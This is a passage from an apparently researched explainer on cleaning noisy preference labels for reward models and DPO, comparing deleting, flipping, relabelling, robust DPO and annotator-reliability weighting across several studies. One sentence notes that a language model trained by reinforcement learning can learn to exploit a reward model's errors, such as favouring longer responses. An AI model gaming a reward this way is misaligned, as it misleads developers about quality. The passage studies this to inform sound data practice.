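|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

In the first row, most of the changes must have cancelled out. About 6.1% of the test pairs went from right to wrong, and about 5.2% went from wrong to right. Many of these were probably close pairs that the model could barely rank.

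The average reward margin was much more sensitive to wrong labels than accuracy was. It halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the small model, and when 32.6% were wrong for a larger one with 2 billion parameters. The Bradley–Terry model shows why the margin can shrink while accuracy stays about the same. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, A's reward is 0.85 higher. If 20% of the labels are then flipped at random, 62% of them favor A and the difference falls to 0.49, but A still has the higher reward.

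A smaller margin does no harm if a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, because the choice depends on how the model ranks them. The researchers also tested this use, with a small language model generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked the response it scored highest from up to 64 of them, and the model trained without swaps then scored that response. Without swaps, picking raised the score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swaps rose, and it disappeared at 50%. But the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as they had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

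This test favours the model without swaps, because the judge learned from the same labels. It also doesn't include reinforcement learning, in which a language model can learn to exploit a reward model's errors. One such error, the correlation between a response's length and its reward, rose from 0.16 without swaps to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped.

The researchers then swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the highest margins or those with the lowest. Swapping the highest-margin pairs left the signal largely intact, while swapping the lowest-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. In the small model, the ranking changed on 23% of test pairs in the first case and 40% in the second. If this holds generally, the errors people are most likely to make, those on close pairs, are also the most harmful.

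The result is surprising, though, because a flipped label affects training most when the model strongly favours the other response, so swaps on clear pairs should do more damage. The paper also doesn't specify whether "lowest" means closest to zero or most negative. This matters because a pair with a very negative margin may have had a wrong label to begin with, in which case swapping would correct it.

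The paper estimates that 10–15% of HH-RLHF's labels were already wrong before the experiment, based on 63% agreement between annotators and researchers, although some of the disagreement must be a matter of taste. If 12% of labels were already wrong, swapping a random 10% would raise the total to about 20% rather than 22%, because some swaps would correct existing errors.

### Deleting, flipping and asking again

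The verifier in the earlier example flags 800 of the 1,000 wrong labels and 900 of the 9,000 correct ones. A developer can delete the flagged pairs, flip their labels or have people judge them again.

| Action | Labels kept | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Delete | 8,300 | 200 | 2.4% |
| Flip | 10,000 | 1,100 | 11% |
| Ask again, with perfect reviewers | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
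| Ask again, with reviewers who err on 10% of pairs | 10,000 | 370 | 3.7% |

Only 47% of the flags are correct, so flipping the flagged labels leaves more errors than there were at the start. Flipping reduces errors only if precision, the share of flags that are correct, exceeds 50%. Several of the verifiers tested on human judgement also had precision below 50%.

Deleting flagged labels requires much less precision than correcting them. Deletion lowers the share of wrong labels whenever precision is higher than the error rate of the whole dataset, which is only 10% here, so the flags just have to be better than random. But it also removes 900 correct labels, which are likely to include more close calls and sincere but unusual choices than a random sample would. Deletion can therefore make the dataset more uniform as well as more accurate.

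Relabelling the flagged pairs keeps them in the dataset and requires 1,700 new judgements, about a sixth of the work of relabelling everything. But if the reviewers mislabel more than 2.4% of the flagged pairs, the final dataset has a higher share of wrong labels than if those pairs had been deleted, though it is also larger.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

These sums count errors but don't measure how well the trained model performs. Yeh and Li built a benchmark, PrefCleanBench, to compare 13 cleaning methods by the models they produce. They applied each method to four datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2), trained the language model Llama3-8B on each cleaned version with DPO, and scored its responses with a separate reward model.

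Eight of the 13 methods use the committees of reward models, reward margins or GPT-4o judgements described earlier. Two don't use the labels and keep 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or variety of topics. The other three use instruction-following difficulty, which compares how well a language model predicts a response with and without the prompt. The table ranks all 13 by average reward across the four datasets, calculated from the published scores.

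| Method | Action | Average reward | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of six reward models | Delete | 6.71 | 4 |
| Variety of prompts | Keep 6,000 | 6.13 | 3 |
| Complexity of prompts | Keep 6,000 | 6.07 | 3 |
| Difficulty gap between the two responses | Delete | 5.92 | 2 |
| Low reward margin | Delete | 5.81 | 3 |
| No cleaning | None | 5.73 | – |
| GPT-4o's judgement | Delete | 5.72 | 3 |
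| GPT-4o's judgement | Flip | 5.20 | 0 |
| Low reward margin | Flip | 5.17 | 1 |
| Difficulty gap between the two responses | Flip | 5.03 | 0 |
| Difficulty of the chosen response | Delete | 4.97 | 0 |
| Majority of six reward models | Flip | 4.92 | 1 |
| All six reward models | Flip | 4.86 | 1 |
| All six reward models | Delete | 4.70 | 1 |

Only five of the 13 cleaning methods Yeh and Li tested did better on average than no cleaning. All five methods that flip flagged labels did worse, and deleting beat flipping in four of the five cases where Yeh and Li tried both.

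Low precision probably explains part of this, but flipping the label also can't fix a pair in which both responses are bad. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs flagged by majority vote and 50 that weren't flagged. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. A model can learn little from such a pair whichever response is labeled better, and deleting the pair solves the problem.

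So the best method may work partly by removing bad prompts rather than wrong labels. The second- and third-place methods support this reading. They don't use the labels and keep less than 4% of the HH-RLHF training pairs, yet the resulting models scored about 0.7 higher than the model trained on the whole dataset.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the labels that all six reward models rejected cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while deleting those that a majority rejected raised it to 8.48. This is hard to explain, because the second set includes all of the first. If the unanimously rejected labels were mostly wrong, deleting them shouldn't have lowered the reward. The main results have no margins of error, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

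Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare responses from models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data, using 200 test prompts. They report how often the model trained on cleaned data won or tied, which makes cleaning look better than it is. If two equally good models tie on 20% of prompts, each has a "win-tie rate" of 60%. Flipping labels according to GPT-4o's judgement lowered the reward on every dataset, but the win-tie rate still averaged 57%.

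Further tests also support the majority vote. It raised the reward in 30 of 32 comparisons across DPO and seven other training methods. Across five base models, it did so in 15 of 20 comparisons, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. NVIDIA had already removed many doubtful pairs from HelpSteer2, so there was less left to gain. The vote also takes little computing time. Scoring HH-RLHF with all six models took less than six hours on four powerful graphics chips.

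However, reward models chose the data and another reward model graded the result. If these models share biases, the trained model could score higher without people liking its responses more. Human judgments on 50 HH-RLHF prompts agreed well with GPT-4o's, which is reassuring for that dataset. Yeh and Li note that without known correct labels, they couldn't measure how many errors each method found or how many correct labels it flagged.

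### RLTHF: a case where flipping helped

*RLTHF* reports a better result for flipping. The researchers flipped every label with a negative reward margin, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on the original labels and another on the flipped ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each model's responses with those of the same model before DPO, on about 4,000 test prompts per dataset.

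| Dataset | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 51.0% | 55.7% |
| TL;DR | 59.4% | 60.2% |

Chance in the choice of prompts could explain the 0.8-point gain on TL;DR, but the gain on HH-RLHF is too large for that. The researchers conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong. But flipping may have helped because it made every label agree with one reward model. That would make the dataset more consistent and so easier to learn from, even if some flips overruled sincere minority choices.

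In PrefCleanBench, by contrast, flipping the labels with the lowest margins in HH-RLHF cut the reward from 6.00 to 5.25. The two projects used different base models and judges, and PrefCleanBench flipped a fixed share of labels instead of those with negative margins. Any of these differences could have affected the results, so the evidence for flipping is weak.

*RLTHF* mainly proposes asking people to label selected pairs. GPT-4o first labels all the data, and a reward model trained on those labels ranks the pairs by margin. The program flips the labels on the pairs with the most negative margins and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people. It then trains a new reward model and repeats the process. The last reward model relabels the whole dataset.

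When people labelled only 6% of HH-RLHF, the trained language model had a win rate of 58.1% if the pairs they labelled were carefully targeted and 52.5% if the same number were chosen at random. On TL;DR, where people labelled 7% of the pairs, the win rates were 62.3% with targeting and 59.8% without it.

But the experiment used the flipped labels in place of answers from people, so every answer came from a dataset that a reward model had already made consistent. Real people would make new mistakes, especially on pairs picked for being difficult.

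A few corrections can also have little effect if other errors stay in the data. In a test on HH-RLHF, adding corrections to the old data raised the reward model's accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8% after five rounds. Accuracy reached 87.7% when the researchers also repeated each human answer four times in the training data and left out many of the remaining doubtful labels.

### Airbnb's filter

Zhao and colleagues tested a filter on labels from working support agents. They trained models on the same batches of data with and without the filter. It removed 14.3% of the training examples for the models that find and rank documents, and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies.

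| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the top 75 | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Relevance of the top 8 documents | 39.4% | 40.2% |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| Overlap between the model's citations and a person's | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| Correctness of replies | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Document finding and citations improved, while the other three measures showed no statistically significant change. So the filter removed over a third of the reply-writing data without measurably changing helpfulness. Either many of the removed examples were adding little, or losing good ones cancelled out the benefit of removing bad ones.

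The gains can't be credited to error detection alone, because the filter did more than check whether labels were consistent with the agent's reply. It also removed examples in which a response didn't follow its prompt, which can happen even when the agent's label is correct. To separate the effects, Airbnb would have to train one model with only the consistency check and another with only the prompt check.

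Three of the five scores without the filter (67.0%, 39.4% and 11.2%) are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a model trained on Airbnb's older, offline annotations. This could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the table compares two sources of labels as well as two ways of filtering them.

Zhao and colleagues report that their document finder did best when its training data included labels that reviewers disputed, while their ranking model did best when trained on undisputed labels. A model that searches ten thousand documents may need many varied examples more than clean ones. These results suggest that developers should choose how strictly to filter labels for each model separately.

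A simpler filter compares the agent's preference with what the agent did next. Training only on clear preferences raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation overlap from 12.3% to 10.9%. When Airbnb also required that the agent had adopted the draft, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation overlap was 13.7%, both modestly above their starting values. However, an agent may reject a good draft for reasons unrelated to its quality.

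### Robust DPO: correcting for errors on average

Instead of cleaning the data, a developer can train in a way that tolerates errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a known share e of labels are random flips. If L is the ordinary DPO loss for a label and L′ is the loss for the opposite label, their loss is:

robust loss = ((1 − e) × L − e × L′) / (1 − 2e)

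With e = 0.1, this becomes:

robust loss = 1.125 × L − 0.125 × L′

Suppose the model gives the better response a lead of 2, as in the first example of a flipped label. The table shows what happens to ten labels, one of which is flipped.

| Loss | Each of nine correct labels | One flipped label | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.327 |
| Robust DPO | −0.123 | 2.377 | 0.127 |

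The robust average equals the average loss that ordinary DPO would give if all ten labels were correct. The flipped label still has a large loss, but the nine correct labels now offset it. They also offset its pull on the model, so the lead is no longer capped at about 2.2. An older method, conservative DPO, adds the two losses instead (0.9 × L + 0.1 × L′). This makes the model more cautious but lowers the cap to about 1.5.

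Robust DPO depends on a good estimate of e. For a correct label, the loss above equals L − 0.125 × lead, which keeps falling as the lead grows. If the data contains no errors but the developer sets e to 0.1, training will push the responses apart without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues choose e by trying several values and testing the results. They also assume that every pair is equally likely to have a flipped label, which is reasonable for random slips but not for mistakes caused by a confident tone.

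They prove, for a simplified kind of language model, that the error in what it learns is at most proportional to:

(1 / (1 − 2e)) × √(d / n)

Here d is the number of parameters trained and n is the number of labels. The bound implies that n labels with a flip rate of e are about as useful as n × (1 − 2e)² clean ones. The 10,000 labels in the cleaning example are therefore equivalent to 6,400 clean ones if the developer does nothing, about 6,100 after flipping the flagged labels, about 7,500 after deleting them, and about 9,200 after perfect reviewers recheck them. These figures are only a guide, because the bound describes random flips, and the errors that remain after a verifier's check aren't random.

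Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on film-review sentiment and on HH-RLHF with artificial flips, and it handled high noise better than ordinary or conservative DPO. In Yeh and Li's later benchmark, robust DPO without cleaning scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets, for example 4.24 versus 6.00 on HH-RLHF. They don't report the flip rate e they assumed, so a poor setting may explain the low scores. Deleting the pairs flagged by the majority vote improved robust DPO on every dataset, which suggests that cleaning is still useful when the training method tolerates noise.

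### Giving reliable annotators more weight

If several people labelled each pair, their disagreements can guide the training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method for this, adapted from a procedure that the statisticians Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979.

A program first guesses whether the true answer for each pair is A, B or a tie. From these guesses it estimates how often each annotator gives each answer when A, B or a tie is correct. It then revises its guesses, giving more weight to the reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the guesses settle. Pairs whose final guess is a tie are dropped from training.

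The method also gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. With five equally reliable annotators and the standard setting, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a four-to-one split 0.64 and a three-to-two split 0.51. Even a three-to-two split therefore counts for more than half as much as a unanimous pair.

Huang and colleagues added the method to DPO and two similar training methods, using two base models and the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. Scores rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of the increases were statistically significant. The table shows how much each part of the method contributed when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO on MultiPref. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length.

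| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Dropping pairs on which annotators felt least confident | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Weighting by agreement only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimating reliability only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from estimating annotators' reliability, which changes the data before training. This step raised the share of pairs treated as ties, and therefore deleted, from 12% to 29%, so much of the benefit may come from deleting contested pairs, even though the method looks like an alternative to cleaning. A useful control would delete the same number of pairs by simple vote counts, without estimating reliability.

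The HelpSteer2 dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone in the same position in the list of labels as one person. The distribution of scores differed between positions, but a score for "annotator 3" can't be used to identify which individuals were careless. The method also assumes that each pair has one true answer, so it can count people with unusual tastes as unreliable.

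### Keeping only the pairs people agree on

A cruder approach is to train only on pairs with high agreement. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this at Apple with a simulated two-legged figure that learned to stand, walk or run. Fifty people compared each pair of short clips, and the majority's answer became the label. The researchers trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 random pairs. A score of 1 means the figure did as well as one trained on the task's true reward.

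| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on random pairs worked better than training on high-agreement pairs on two of the three tasks, and the difference on the third was within the normal variation between runs. Low-agreement pairs were the worst choice on all three tasks. The high- and low-agreement groups differed less than they could have because only 173 pairs were usable and 27 of them were in both groups.

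With 50 votes per pair, a few wrong clicks would rarely change the majority's answer, so low agreement in this experiment mostly meant that a pair was close, not that its label was wrong. Metcalf and colleagues were in effect testing what happens when a developer removes difficult comparisons, and on two tasks the model learned less without them. Movement tasks are very different from text, but a verifier that mistakes difficult pairs for wrong labels could harm a language model's training data in the same way.
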